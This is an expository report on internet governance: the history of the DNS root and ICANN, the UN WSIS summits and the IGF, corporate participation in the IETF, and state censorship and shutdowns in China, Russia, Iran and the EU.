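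Names under .com were harder to keep out of politics because they had become valuable. Network Solutions, a private company, had the sole right to register them under a National Science Foundation contract that, from 1995, let it charge $50 a year for each name. Postel and the Internet Society backed a plan to create seven new top-level domains and let many companies sell names in them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency where governments set telecommunications policy, also supported the plan. The US government did not support it and was writing its own plan.

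On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of the root servers. Twelve of the 13 servers copied the root file from the one that Network Solutions ran. Postel asked operators to copy it from a machine at his university instead, and eight of the 12 switched. Users noticed nothing, because the file was the same. But if Postel had then added a domain to his copy, most of the root servers would have carried it.

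Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser in charge of internet policy, demanded that Postel undo the change. Postel called it a test and complied.

Postel had no legal authority over most of the operators, who had followed him because they trusted him. Their trust let him move most of the root in a day, but he could not keep it there once the government objected. In 1998, six years after the engineers had overruled their own leaders, Postel, the most respected engineer among them, gave way to a state. The immediate winners were the US government, which had established that nobody could move the root without its approval, and Network Solutions, whose server remained the source of the file.

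### ICANN under US contract

Two days after Postel's email, the government published its draft plan. The final version, in June 1998, called for a private non-profit body to take over the lists and for US oversight to end by September 2000. ICANN was incorporated on 30 September 1998. Postel, who was to be its chief technical officer, died on 16 October.

*The problem of future users* summarises four pressures to which Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar who later sat on ICANN's board, traced ICANN's creation. Businesses wanted an end to the monopoly on registering names. Trademark owners wanted a way to recover names from other people. Governments wanted recognition of their national domains, and many people wanted new general domains.

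The first two groups gained most quickly. In 1999 ICANN accredited competing companies to sell .com names and adopted a procedure that lets a trademark owner reclaim a name without going to court. Network Solutions lost its monopoly on sales but kept the central .com database, and Verisign bought the company in 2000. Governments got an advisory committee. The IETF kept control of its own standards, and ICANN took over the clerical work of recording the numbers those standards use.

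US oversight continued after 2000. Until 2016, ICANN processed each request to change the root file, the Department of Commerce approved it, and Verisign made the edit. Officials mostly checked that ICANN had followed its procedures, and the United States never used its position to remove a country's domain. But in August 2005, after nearly 6,000 people had complained, a Commerce official asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography. ICANN's board rejected the domain in 2006 and accepted it in 2011. Other governments also disliked .xxx, so US pressure may not have decided the matter, but only the United States could refuse to put a domain into the root.

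### What governments wanted at the UN summits

The UN held its World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. China, Brazil and many developing countries reasonably objected that one government, the United States, supervised a resource they all relied on. Several wanted to move this supervision to the ITU or a new intergovernmental council, which would have put the United States on the same footing as other countries but also placed governments above engineers and companies.

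The Geneva meeting couldn't settle the question, so the UN set up a working group with members from governments, business and civil society. The group listed several options, including a council, without choosing one. The United States announced in June 2005 that it would keep its role in the root. The compromise in Tunis left ICANN unchanged and created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting for "multi-stakeholder policy dialogue" with no decision-making power.

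Historians disagree about how much the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) did for multistakeholder governance. The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a group of academics, argues that the internet community had established self-government between 1996 and 2000, and that WSIS began as governments' hostile reaction to it. The Tunis Agenda divided up roles and reserved international public policy for governments. IGP considers this division unworkable. The .xxx case supports its reasoning that a decision about domain names is usually both technical and political.

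The Tunis summit also called for "enhanced cooperation", a vague phrase meant to give governments an equal say. Kleinwächter writes in CircleID's *WSIS+20* that 20 years of discussing it produced only two reports, both controversial. Governments tried again through the ITU in December 2012, when 89 countries signed a new telecommunications treaty in Dubai and 55 did not. Many of the 55, including the United States, feared the treaty would give governments more authority over the internet.

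### The end of the US contract in 2016

Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance made US oversight of the root harder to defend, even though the surveillance hadn't relied on that oversight. In March 2014 the US government said it would give up its role if the internet community could agree on a replacement. It ruled out any plan that put another government or an intergovernmental body in charge.

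The community took two years to agree on a plan. Four US states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. Changes to the root no longer need a government's approval. ICANN's organised constituencies, which include domain businesses, address registries and user groups, gained the power to reject its budget and remove its directors.

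Those constituencies gained most. Other governments gained formal equality with the United States, but only as advisers, which is less than many had asked for in Tunis. ICANN's board can still reject governments' unanimous advice, although it now needs 60% of its votes to do so. The United States lost its veto but kept some influence, because ICANN is still a Californian corporation that must obey American courts and sanctions law. Verisign still edits the root zone file and runs .com.

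### New IP

Three years later, a dispute over a protocol raised the question of governments' role again. In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese telephone companies and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU develop a "New IP". Besides its data, an ordinary IP packet carries little more than addresses, and routers deliver it when they can. A New IP packet could also carry instructions, such as a deadline in milliseconds, and its addresses could vary in length to suit anything from a factory sensor to a satellite. Huawei said that future uses such as remote surgery and holograms would need such delivery guarantees.

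Routers would have to read and act on far more information about each packet, which would reverse much of end-to-end design. Critics also feared that the protocol would make it easier to identify users and cut them off. Huawei replied that the work was purely technical. The IETF told the ITU in March 2020 that engineers could meet the stated needs by extending existing protocols, and that some of this work was already under way. The ITU never adopted the proposal, though critics think parts of it have returned under other names.

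The proposal was too sketchy to show whether its designers wanted more control over users, but their choice of forum is more revealing. Huawei could easily have taken New IP to the IETF. Attendance lists in CircleID's *The IETF Evolution* (2021) show that Huawei and its American research arm, Futurewei, sent 81 people to an IETF meeting later in 2019, more than any other company. But the idea would have needed rough consensus there among engineers, many of whom saw no need for it, whereas governments have the final say at the ITU.

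### The 2025 UN review

The UN's 20-year review of WSIS nearly failed. Governments began the final negotiations on 9 December 2025, and two days later most of the draft's 127 paragraphs were in dispute. According to Kleinwächter, the United States said it couldn't support the next version and hinted that it would demand a vote. A group of American technology organisations then wrote to urge the State Department to keep supporting the IGF. The General Assembly's president put together a compromise overnight, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 17 December as resolution 80/173.

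The resolution made the IGF permanent, which the UN had previously renewed for five or ten years at a time. According to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), the department that hosts the IGF expects to need $1.27 million and six posts to carry out the resolution, both of which depend on the UN having the cash. IISD, a research institute, says the next full review is due in 2035.

The hardest argument about the forum was over a separate track for governments. Russia and some developing countries wanted one that could negotiate recommendations, which Kleinwächter saw as an attempt to introduce enhanced cooperation indirectly. *WSIS+20* (2025), an analysis by the advocacy group Global Partners Digital, describes the result as a dialogue among governments in which all other stakeholders may take part. The text does not specify how this will work.

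The United States let the resolution pass but listed many reservations. It objected to "international organizations setting a standard that legitimizes international governance of the Internet". It also rejected references to hate speech and disinformation, and to the UN's new scientific panel on AI, but said it would continue to support the multistakeholder approach. By contrast, the Group of 77, which represents developing countries and negotiated alongside China, wanted the text to recognise that richer countries bear more responsibility for closing the digital divide.

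The Internet Society's director of partnerships, Israel Rosas, called the outcome "a significant victory" in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (2025), because the IGF can now plan for the long term and the UN has again endorsed the multistakeholder model behind it. IGP had wanted to end WSIS and make the IGF independent. It thinks the UN has absorbed the IGF instead, and that this could either spread multistakeholder habits within the UN or make internet governance more like ordinary diplomacy.

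"Swallowed" overstates the change, because the UN Secretary-General had convened the IGF since its first meeting in 2006 and a UN department already housed its staff. Rosas's "victory" overstates it too, since the UN made permanent a forum that can't decide anything. The IGF's permanent status doesn't affect the root, the address lists or the IETF's standards.

Kleinwächter finds the new text's wording encouraging. It uses the terms "multistakeholder" and "stakeholders" 51 times, compared with 22 in the Tunis Agenda, which was almost as long. But he reports that negotiators shut everyone except governments out of the final talks. Even the advisory board created to link the talks with outside groups couldn't attend as a silent observer. He thinks many governments support the model in words only. That resembles norm erosion, except that governments never closely followed the norm of including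 other stakeholders in UN negotiations.

The debate in 2026 has been about how to make the permanent forum useful. In July, Concettina Cassa and Anriette Esterhuysen argued in CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF* that it needs more timely results and closer links to the bodies that make policy, but should still not negotiate texts. The first forum since the resolution opens in Nairobi on 14 December and will be an early chance to see how governments use their dialogue. APC (2026), a network of civil society groups, reports that organisers expect more than 9,000 participants.

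### From researchers to company employees at the IETF

While diplomats argued over the forum, the IETF's membership changed with far less attention. Its first meeting, in January 1986, drew 21 people from US government agencies and their contractors. In 2001, according to CircleID, a meeting drew nearly 2,100 people from 794 organisations, including 104 people from the equipment maker Cisco. *Identifying temporal trends in IETF participation* (Hardaker and Bartlett, 2021) found that the organisations that wrote the most RFCs before 1990 were universities and laboratories, and that most of the leading ones afterwards were companies. This contrast slightly overstates the change, because BBN, the contractor that sent the most people to the first meeting, was also a company. But the government was paying for BBN's work, whereas Cisco had products to sell.

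*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) has the best figures on RFC authors and covers RFCs published from 2001 to 2020.

| Share of RFC authors | 2001 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest affiliations | 25.6% | 35.4% |
| Academic institutions | 8.1% | 13.6% |
| North America | 75% | 44% |
| Europe | 17% | 40% |
| Asia | 6% | 14% |

Cisco employed about 12% of the authors in 2020, Huawei 7.1% and Google 3.8%. The growing share of the ten largest affiliations may overstate how far a few companies were taking over, because the ten are the largest over the whole period, and Huawei and Google barely featured before 2005. Their combined 10.9% in 2020 is more than the group's whole increase of 9.8 percentage points. Some of the companies they displaced may have been just as dominant in their time. *Two Decades of IETF Affiliations* (Zhang,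 McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) followed 6,940 organisations from 2001 to 2023 and found that concentration had stayed roughly level while the number of individuals fell.

Academics' share of authors also grew after 2001. The move from research to business therefore happened mostly in the 1990s, when the internet became commercial, and it hasn't continued at the same pace.

In the IETF's 2025 survey of participants, 53.3% of respondents worked in business, 22.2% in academia, 9.2% in civil society and 8.3% in government. The people who chose to answer may differ from those who write the standards. For example, only 11.2% of respondents were from Asia, but the IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics* for the five years to April 2024 list 769 authors from China, almost as many as the 772 from the European Union. Those statistics include drafts that never became RFCs, and they give no country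 for more than 40% of authors.

### Do open bodies favour rich companies and countries?

Anyone may join the IETF, but getting a proposal published is much harder. The median RFC published in 2020 had taken 1,170 days, more than three years, from first draft to publication, up from 469 days in 2001. An engineer whose employer pays for that time and for travel to meetings can see a proposal through, but a volunteer usually can't. Perkins, Castro and colleagues accept in *Analysing Internet Standards Data* (2026) that participation may depend on time, money and an employer's support even when the rules are open. Ten Oever describes the IETF as open to everyone in theory but dominated in practice by employees of transnational corporations.

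Participation in internet governance has been concentrated in richer regions. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) reports that earlier research on the W3C consistently found large American and European companies in the lead. When ICANN invited applications for new top-level domains in 2012, at $185,000 each, it received 1,930, of which 911 came from North America and 17 from Africa. Africa and South America each supplied about 0.5% of RFC authors in 2020. During the UN review, members of the Group of 77 complained that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly made the decisions that affected everyone else.

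A large company can also settle much of a question by deploying its technology before discussion starts. Google brought QUIC to the IETF only after deploying it, as it had done with SPDY, the basis of an earlier version of HTTP. Welzl, Oepen and colleagues ask in *Collaboration in the IETF* whether collaboration is still "real" when big companies deploy first and discuss later.

Defenders of the IETF reply that a company can't gain votes by sending more staff, because the IETF doesn't vote. In a 2023 message to the internet history list, *IETF relevance (was Memories of Flag Day?)*, Vint Cerf wrote that its working groups still cooperated well across corporate boundaries, with some notable exceptions. QUIC partly supports his view. The working group started from a design that Google had chosen, but it spent five years revising it and replaced Google's method of setting up encryption with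 a standard one, which Google then adopted.

The IETF's 2025 survey suggests that the benefits of openness depend on experience. Regular participants agreed strongly that they could share their views in working groups. For several years, though, newcomers have been slightly more likely to discourage others from taking part than to recommend it. Gaining experience takes time and money, so this result supports the critics more than the defenders.

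Defenders argue more convincingly that the alternatives have similar problems. Intergovernmental bodies give each state one vote, which helps small countries, but rich countries can still afford larger delegations and more experts. A government may also speak for its ministries rather than its citizens, and dissidents and small companies have no seat. In the final UN talks of December 2025, civil society groups from poor countries had no more access than Google.

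Funding could reduce the inequality without changing who decides. For the new round of domain applications planned for 2026, ICANN set a fee of $227,000 but offered discounts of 75 to 85% to applicants who qualified for support. The IETF allows remote attendance, which made up 43% of registrations for its 2025 meetings. Neither measure pays an engineer in Nairobi to work on a standard for three years, as Cisco or Huawei can pay its own engineers.

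## State control over national parts of the internet

The governments that failed to win control of the root at the Tunis summit still had authority over the cables, companies and people on their own territory, and they could use it without anyone's agreement. Digital sovereignty is a state's claim to authority over the networks, data and services within its borders. In the 1990s many internet users believed that no state could enforce such a claim.

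### Barlow's declaration and the Yahoo case

The best-known statement of that belief was a protest against an American law. On 8 February 1996, President Clinton signed a telecommunications act that restricted indecent material online. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was in Davos, Switzerland, and wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in reply the same day. He told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather" (Barlow, 1996). David Clark, in his 1992 slide, had rejected kings and presidents as a way of writing standards, and Barlow extended the idea to everything people did online.

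Much of Barlow's declaration is about rights, but it also contains two predictions. He thought governments had no means of enforcement worth fearing, because people online had no bodies to coerce. He also expected the "guard posts" that China, France, Russia and others were putting up to work only briefly.

Barlow accepted that governments would go on ruling people's bodies. This was a larger concession than it seemed, since everyone online is physically somewhere and nearly every server is in some country. In *Who Controls the Internet*, the law professors Goldsmith and Wu (2006) describe how governments reasserted their authority over the following decade. According to Movius (2007), their main argument is that governments rule the internet by coercing local intermediaries, such as internet providers and companies with staff or property in the country.

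One of Goldsmith and Wu's cases concerned Yahoo, whose auction site in California listed Nazi memorabilia. French law forbids trade in such goods, and in 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep them from French users, according to the Hoover Institution. Yahoo protested that it couldn't tell where its visitors were, but experts told the court that IP addresses would identify about 70% of those in France. The court could also reach the assets of Yahoo's French subsidiary, and Yahoo soon banned the items from its auctions. Goldsmith and Wu concluded that physical coercion by governments "remains far more important than anyone expected".

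In the review *The New Cyber-Conservatism*, internet governance scholar Mueller (2006) accused Goldsmith and Wu of "premature triumphalism" on behalf of the nation-state. On the narrow question of whether states can enforce their rules, events over the next 20 years supported Goldsmith and Wu. Even the indecency rules that had provoked Barlow were struck down by a state institution, the US Supreme Court, in 1997.

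### Where a state can intervene

Suppose a government wants to stop its residents from reading news.example, whose server is abroad. It can start by ordering internet providers to make their resolvers, which look up the addresses of sites, return a false address or none. Readers can switch to a foreign resolver, so Iran has also blocked resolvers that accept encrypted queries, according to Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026). If the name belongs to the country's own top-level domain, the government can have the name suspended, and then nobody in any country can find the site by name.

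Providers can also drop every packet addressed to the site's server, which is the main method in Myanmar. But thousands of websites may share an address at a large host such as Cloudflare, so blocking one may block the rest.

Traffic inspection is more precise. Even when a page is encrypted, the browser usually sends the site's name unencrypted at the start of the connection. A filter on the path can look for that name and slow or break the connection. Such a filter is a middlebox that acts against the wishes of both the reader and the site's operator. Readers can respond with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a server in another country, so the filter sees only that server's address. Governments then try to detect and block VPNs.

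Filtering is easier if traffic crosses the border in only a few places. In July 2025, Kyrgyzstan's president gave one company, ElKat, a monopoly on international traffic, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the annual survey by the American non-profit Freedom House (Vesteinsson, 2026). The state had nationalised ElKat earlier that month. The monopoly was supposed to last a year from August 2025, but in August 2026 the authorities proposed extending it.

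Other controls work through companies. Apple and Google decide which apps most phones can easily install, so a government can make an app hard to get nationwide by ordering those two firms to remove it from their stores. Data-location rules require companies to keep residents' data on servers inside the country, where the police can reach the servers and the staff. The bluntest measure is a shutdown, in which operators stop carrying traffic in a district or the entire country, often on mobile networks only.

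| Point of control | Founding norm most affected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Openness | Some users can't find sites that others can |
| Routing | Openness | Operators can't choose their own links abroad |
| Traffic inspection | End-to-end design | The network interferes with what hosts send |
| App stores | Openness | Developers need permission to reach users |
| Data-location rules | Openness | A small service can't serve every country from one server |
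| Shutdown | Openness | People can't connect at all |

Multistakeholder governance suffers whenever a ministry or security service imposes these measures without consulting anyone else.

### China's filter and its doctrine

On 1 February 1996, a week before Barlow declared national borders obsolete online, China's State Council ordered that all international internet traffic pass through channels run by the telecommunications ministry. A few state-owned operators still carry that traffic, so China can filter it at a small number of points. The filtering system, known as the Great Firewall, combines false answers to domain name lookups, blocked IP addresses and traffic inspection.

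China's firewall blocks Google, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and WhatsApp, among many others. The Internet Society recorded these blocks continuously from January 2019 to the end of 2025, though they began earlier. Chinese companies offer similar services and follow the state's rules on censorship and surveillance. These substitutes probably help explain why the firewall has lasted, because most people can search, chat and shop without crossing it.

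China's leaders justify the system with a doctrine of cyber sovereignty. In a speech in Wuzhen in December 2015, Xi Jinping said that every country had the right to choose its own path of online development, set its own rules, and take part in international governance as an equal. Many developing countries also demanded an equal part in governance at the UN summits, and that demand is hard to fault. But a right for each country to choose its own path and rules puts no limit on what a government may do to its own population. China has required people to register for internet services under their real names since at least 2012, and in June 2025 officials drafted a list of "harmful" information that services should hide from minors. Vesteinsson notes that the list largely protects the Communist Party's account of itself.

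### Russia's move from filtering to disconnection

Russia moved to control its network later, after many private providers had built it and connected it to the outside world. Its "sovereign internet" law took effect on 1 November 2019. Human Rights Watch's *Russia New Law Expands Government Control Online* (2019) explains that providers had to install equipment that can track, filter and reroute traffic, and that the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, can use this equipment to block content without a court order. The law also provided for an alternative domain name system. Lindenau (2019) quotes an official named Levin, who said the aim was an internet that would survive "external influences, such as a massive hacker attack".

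Russia imposed its largest blocks after invading Ukraine. In March 2022 it blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter (now X), along with independent Russian news outlets and foreign ones such as the BBC. At first the blocks varied between internet providers because each carried them out separately. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) found that by mid-2025 most people needed a VPN to reach Instagram, Facebook or YouTube, and that careful users kept several in case some stopped working.

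Russia has since blocked WhatsApp and restricted Telegram, while officials promote a state-backed messenger called MAX. In July 2026 the Federal Security Service (FSB) charged Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in absentia with assisting terrorist activity, according to Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026). The article counts 16 countries that have restricted the app at some point. To promote domestic services, Russia also makes sellers install Russian apps on new devices under a measure known as the "law against Apple", which *Circumventing the Sovereignization of the Russian Internet* discusses.

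Since 2025 the FSB has also ordered operators to turn off mobile internet for days at a time. Moscow lost mobile internet for 19 days in March 2026. In part of the Ulyanovsk region, officials said the restrictions would last until the war ended. The FSB says Ukrainian drones can navigate by mobile networks, which is a plausible military reason for local cuts. That reason doesn't explain the blocks on messengers and VPNs, which also apply to home connections.

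The government has tried to make these cuts easier to live with. In September 2025 it introduced a list of "socially significant" services that should stay available during a shutdown, including state media, MAX and the social network VK. Everything else is blocked, whereas a filter normally blocks only what the state has banned. But during the restrictions around Victory Day in May 2026, people reported that they couldn't reach even the approved sites.

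Russians have resisted more than the comparison with China might suggest, partly because they were used to foreign apps. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) reports that people downloaded the five most popular VPNs 9.2 million times from Google's store in March 2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier. Some carry a second phone just for MAX because they fear the FSB can read it, although MAX's owner denies that it tracks people. In April, banks, government offices and large shops began blocking users who had a VPN on. The same month, President Putin, whose approval rating had fallen by almost ten points since February, told lawmakers that relying only on bans was "counterproductive".

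Meduza's *Russia could soon make some blocked websites disappear worldwide* (2026) describes draft rules for domain names ending in .ru, .рф and .su. A coordination centre now sets the rules for the companies that register these names. Under the draft, the digital ministry would set those rules with the FSB's approval, and Roskomnadzor or the security agencies could have a domain suspended immediately. If the registration company didn't act within three hours, the operator of the top-level domain could suspend the domain instead. Unlike an ordinary Russian block, a suspension would also cut off readers abroad.

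### Iran's two shutdowns

Iran went furthest in 2026. In January, as protests spread across the country and the authorities killed thousands of people, the government imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, it imposed another that kept most Iranians offline for about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown Freedom House has recorded. The Internet Society's report dates a single shutdown from 8 January and calls it ongoing, but it does not cover the months in between, so Freedom House's dates are more reliable.

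Iran's authorities let a privileged few keep their access to the global internet throughout the shutdown. By May, operators were selling access through "Internet Pro" packages, at five times the usual price, to customers who agreed to surveillance. The state also jammed Starlink, the satellite service that might have let people bypass the national network. Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026) reports that Iran's Freedom House score fell from 13 to 9 out of 100.

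The examples of Iran and Russia suggest a link between the milder forms of digital sovereignty and the harshest one, the shutdown. A government that cuts all traffic also stops banks, shops and its own offices from working, which is a strong reason not to do it. Once enough services run on servers inside the country, the government can cut the foreign links and keep the domestic ones. Data-location rules and national apps can therefore make a long shutdown less disruptive, even if a government adopted them for other reasons.

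### The European Union's rules and its dependence

The European Union also uses the word "sovereignty", but mainly to mean making foreign companies follow European law and depending less on American ones.

The EU enforces its rules online mainly through fines rather than filters. Under its data protection law, a company can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States without enough protection, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These penalties work as Goldsmith and Wu described, because the companies have offices and customers in Europe. Companies can also challenge the fines in court, while few would try to challenge an order from Roskomnadzor. The EU does sometimes block websites. In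 March 2022 it banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and internet providers had to cut off their sites.

The second aim, reducing dependence on American companies, is harder. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of Europe's cloud market. Storing data in Europe doesn't remove the dependence, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they keep it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to the US government without France's consent.

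Europe has responded by trying to make alternatives easier to use. Its Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor and, from January 2027, bans them from charging for the switch. The EU also helped fund DNS4EU, an optional public resolver that opened in June 2025 as an alternative to American ones. Neither measure restricts what Europeans can reach, and the Data Act serves openness by making it harder for a dominant company to lock in its customers. But neither has yet produced a European company as large as the three American ones.

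### How many shutdowns there are

The most widely quoted count of internet shutdowns comes from Access Now, a digital rights group. In its report *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95, India 65, Pakistan 20 and Russia 19. Armed conflict led to 125 of the shutdowns in 2025, and protests or political instability led to 64.

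Access Now's coalition defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption that makes the internet or electronic communications unusable for a particular population or place, so the count can include both a nationwide blackout and a block on a single messaging app. In 2025, it also included 18 shutdowns caused by seven foreign perpetrators.

Several governments turn off the internet during school exams to prevent cheating, and counts of these shutdowns depend heavily on the unit used. Access Now counted 11 in 2025, while the Internet Society counted 59. Access Now treats a whole exam period as one shutdown, so Iraq accounted for six of its 11. Those six periods included 52 disruptions, 36 nationwide and 16 in Iraqi Kurdistan. If Access Now had counted each of them separately, its exam total would have been 57, close to the Internet Society's, and its world total would have been 359 instead of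 313.

Shutdown counts also depend on who does the counting. Indian law requires the government to publish its shutdown orders, which makes its shutdowns easier to find than those of a government that denies them. *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports that a project run by the VPN provider Amnezia recorded 80 disruptions in 36 Russian regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. That is four times Access Now's Russian total for all of 2025. The restrictions may have grown, but Amnezia probably also counts smaller incidents, and it has a commercial interest in the results because people buy its product when the internet fails.

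Most internet shutdowns are short, but many blocks on particular services that last beyond their first months become permanent. In the Internet Society's data for 2019 to 2025, 71% of shutdowns lasted a day or less and 95% ended within 30 days. Service blocks that were still active had been in place for a median of more than 900 days.

Governments may copy one another's shutdowns. In the same data, a country with no recorded shutdown had a 9.5% chance of its first in a given year if a neighbour had one the year before, compared with about 1% otherwise. The Internet Society cautions that neighbours often share wars and political crises, which could produce the same pattern. If imitation plays a part, shutdowns are spreading among states roughly as Finnemore and Sikkink described norms spreading, and they are competing with the norm of openness.

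Freedom House uses a broader measure, scoring each country out of 100 on 21 questions about access, censorship and users' rights, so a country can lose points for arresting bloggers even if its network never fails. In the year to May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries it assessed and improved in 8, which Freedom House calls the 16th consecutive global decline. It had paused its coverage of 34 other countries, so the totals aren't comparable with the previous year's. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) report in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries the survey rates as free.

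Some countries improved after a change of government. Bangladesh had often cut the internet during opposition rallies. After protesters forced out its prime minister in 2024, it went a full year without a shutdown for the first time since 2016.

### The case for sovereignty and the case against

People who live under an elected government have good reasons to want its laws to apply online. If France had been unable to enforce its ban on Nazi goods, an American company would in effect have decided what sellers could offer to the French. Barlow expected good rules to emerge from users' ethics and "enlightened self-interest". The history of spam and third-party cookies suggests that the rules that emerged often suited advertisers, browser makers and large email providers. Where a few companies already make the rules, a government that overrides them takes power from those companies, not from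 a self-governing community.

Countries outside the United States also object to depending on it. They relied on a domain name root that the US government supervised until 2016, and most still rely on American companies for hosting, phones and cloud services. A government that depends on suppliers in another country has to consider what would happen if that country ordered those suppliers to cut off service. China and Russia make this argument for their own purposes, which doesn't make it false, and European governments now make it too.

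The argument from democracy depends on whether the government answers to the people it restricts. Barlow's declaration complained that governments had not asked for users' consent, a charge that was weak against the US Congress but is strong against Iran or Myanmar's junta. Rosson and Anthonio linked 70 of the shutdowns in 2025 to grave human rights abuses such as killings and torture. Shutdowns make these abuses harder to document and keep people from warning each other. In Tamu, a township in Myanmar, an aid worker said residents took shelter whenever their phones lost signal, because they had learned that an airstrike usually followed.

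Elections alone don't prevent abuse either. India's elected government cut off Jammu and Kashmir for more than 550 days from August 2019, the longest shutdown on record in a democracy. Independent courts help more. In 2025 a West African regional court ruled that Senegal had shut down the internet unlawfully, and Kenyan groups have challenged four shutdowns in Kenya's High Court.

Recent measures to restrict children's use of social media in Australia, Turkey and the United States have much the same aim, but the risk to users depends largely on who holds the age-check data and whether a court can intervene. Australia's ban for under-16s took effect in December 2025 and led platforms to delete around five million accounts by March. In one early survey, 85% of the children under 16 said they were still using social media. To enforce such a law, platforms must also check adults' ages, often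 with a face scan or identity document. Turkey regularly jails people for what they post, and its parliament passed a bill in April 2026 that would run these checks through a government identity system. In the United States, 19 states had passed age limits for social media by June 2026, but courts had paused most of them, mainly on free speech grounds.

### Has the internet split?

Critics of digital sovereignty often warn of fragmentation, in which the global internet breaks into national ones. The Internet Society already describes China's network as a national intranet. That description is fair for an ordinary user in Shanghai, who can't reach much of what people elsewhere read and use.

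At the technical level, the network has split much less. China, Russia and Iran all use the Internet Protocol and draw their addresses from the same global pool as everyone else. Their national domains remain in the root that ICANN manages. Under Russia's draft rules on domains, suspending a .ru name would remove a site worldwide, but only because resolvers in other countries still follow the shared root to Russia's registry. If Russia had moved to a separate system of names, the suspension would take effect only inside the country.

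VPNs can work only while packets still cross the border and both sides use the same protocols. Iran's "Internet Pro" customers reached the global internet over the national network without any new technology, because their operators stopped blocking them. A change of policy can quickly undo separation by blocking, whereas incompatible addresses or protocols would take years to reconcile.

Domain names are a partial exception. When the Great Firewall returns a false address for a blocked site, the same name leads to different places depending on where the user is, which a single root is meant to prevent. Russia's alternative name system could allow a larger split if the state filled it with different records. Huawei's New IP could have divided the protocols themselves, but the ITU never adopted it.

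Mueller argued in *Will the Internet Fragment?* (2017) that "fragmentation" is the wrong word for most state control of the internet. He thinks governments are trying to align the internet with their borders while keeping the benefits of a shared network. Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit his view. Even the harshest governments have kept a connection for the people and businesses they favour, and have focused on controlling who else may use it.

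## Which founding norms held, and whether the others were ever followed

At least one of the early engineers' shared choices, the Internet Protocol, has lasted. Even governments that block most foreign websites still use it. A norm can erode only if people once followed it, and historians have questioned whether people ever followed the norms that supposedly eroded. The early network was less open and more dependent on the state than its admirers often claim.

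### The accounts that nobody wanted to keep

*Making the Unaccountable Internet* (Cooper and Vidan, 2022) tests the common story that the internet has no good way to establish who used what because its designers were committed to end-to-end design, and that nobody foresaw the result. It checks this story against the RFCs from the 1970s and 1980s that mention accounting, a term that at first meant little more than billing.

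ARPA had bought computers for its research sites since 1962 and paid little attention to how the sites used them. By the end of 1971, when the first phase of the ARPANET was nearly finished, ARPA expected the 15 connected sites to let strangers at the other sites use their machines. Richard Mills, who ran MIT's computing services, asked whether an unknown user or a local researcher should come first. Sites could have billed remote users, but their own researchers wanted free use of other sites' computers.

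Fetching a file normally meant logging in to an account that the remote site could bill, but users discovered that they could skip the login by telling the remote machine to mail them the file. Rob Bressler, an engineer at the contractor BBN, proposed officially allowing free transfers without a login. His colleague Ken Pogran objected that somebody paid for the processor time each transfer used, then suggested billing ARPA. Neither man wanted to charge the researcher who had asked for the file.

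In 1971 Robert Kahn tried to settle the accounting problem with a list of ten questions, including who would run the network and what each site would charge, but he recommended putting off any automated system. In 1988 David Clark ranked accountability last among seven secondary goals of the internet's design. By the end of the 1980s the internet connected organisations that didn't trust one another. Clark and Deborah Estrin then argued for routing rules that would let each organisation control and record who used its part of the network. That would have put accounting inside the network, which a strict reading of Clark's own end-to-end argument did not allow.

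Cooper and Vidan refute the claim that the internet lacked accounting by accident. Engineers discussed it for almost 20 years and kept postponing it because it was difficult and dull, and ARPA was paying. When Clark's economist friend told him that he had botched the protocols for routing money, the friend was describing work that the engineers had knowingly put off.

Cooper and Vidan are less convincing when they argue that sites failed to share computers partly because there was no accounting. The historian Janet Abbate blames the difficulty of using the network. A survey from early 1972 found that the network's services ran without trouble only 35% of the time, which would have discouraged people even if billing had worked.

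### How far the founders followed their own norms

End-to-end design was also less settled than it later sounded. *Engineering a Principle* (Gillespie, 2006) traces the term from the 1970s, when engineers argued over it as a description. Calling it a "principle" helped one side end some of those arguments. It also made the term easy to use in political manifestos, advertisements and legal briefs, where it meant much more than a rule about where to check a file for errors.

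The ARPANET followed the principle only in part. Its hosts depended on the switching computers to deliver messages reliably until TCP took over that job in 1983. BBN also ran a control centre, staffed day and night by the mid-1970s, that could repair distant switching computers over the network. Alex McKenzie, who ran the centre, recalled that users needed a single place to call when something broke. Some engineers disliked the idea of a control centre because they thought a well-designed network should run itself.

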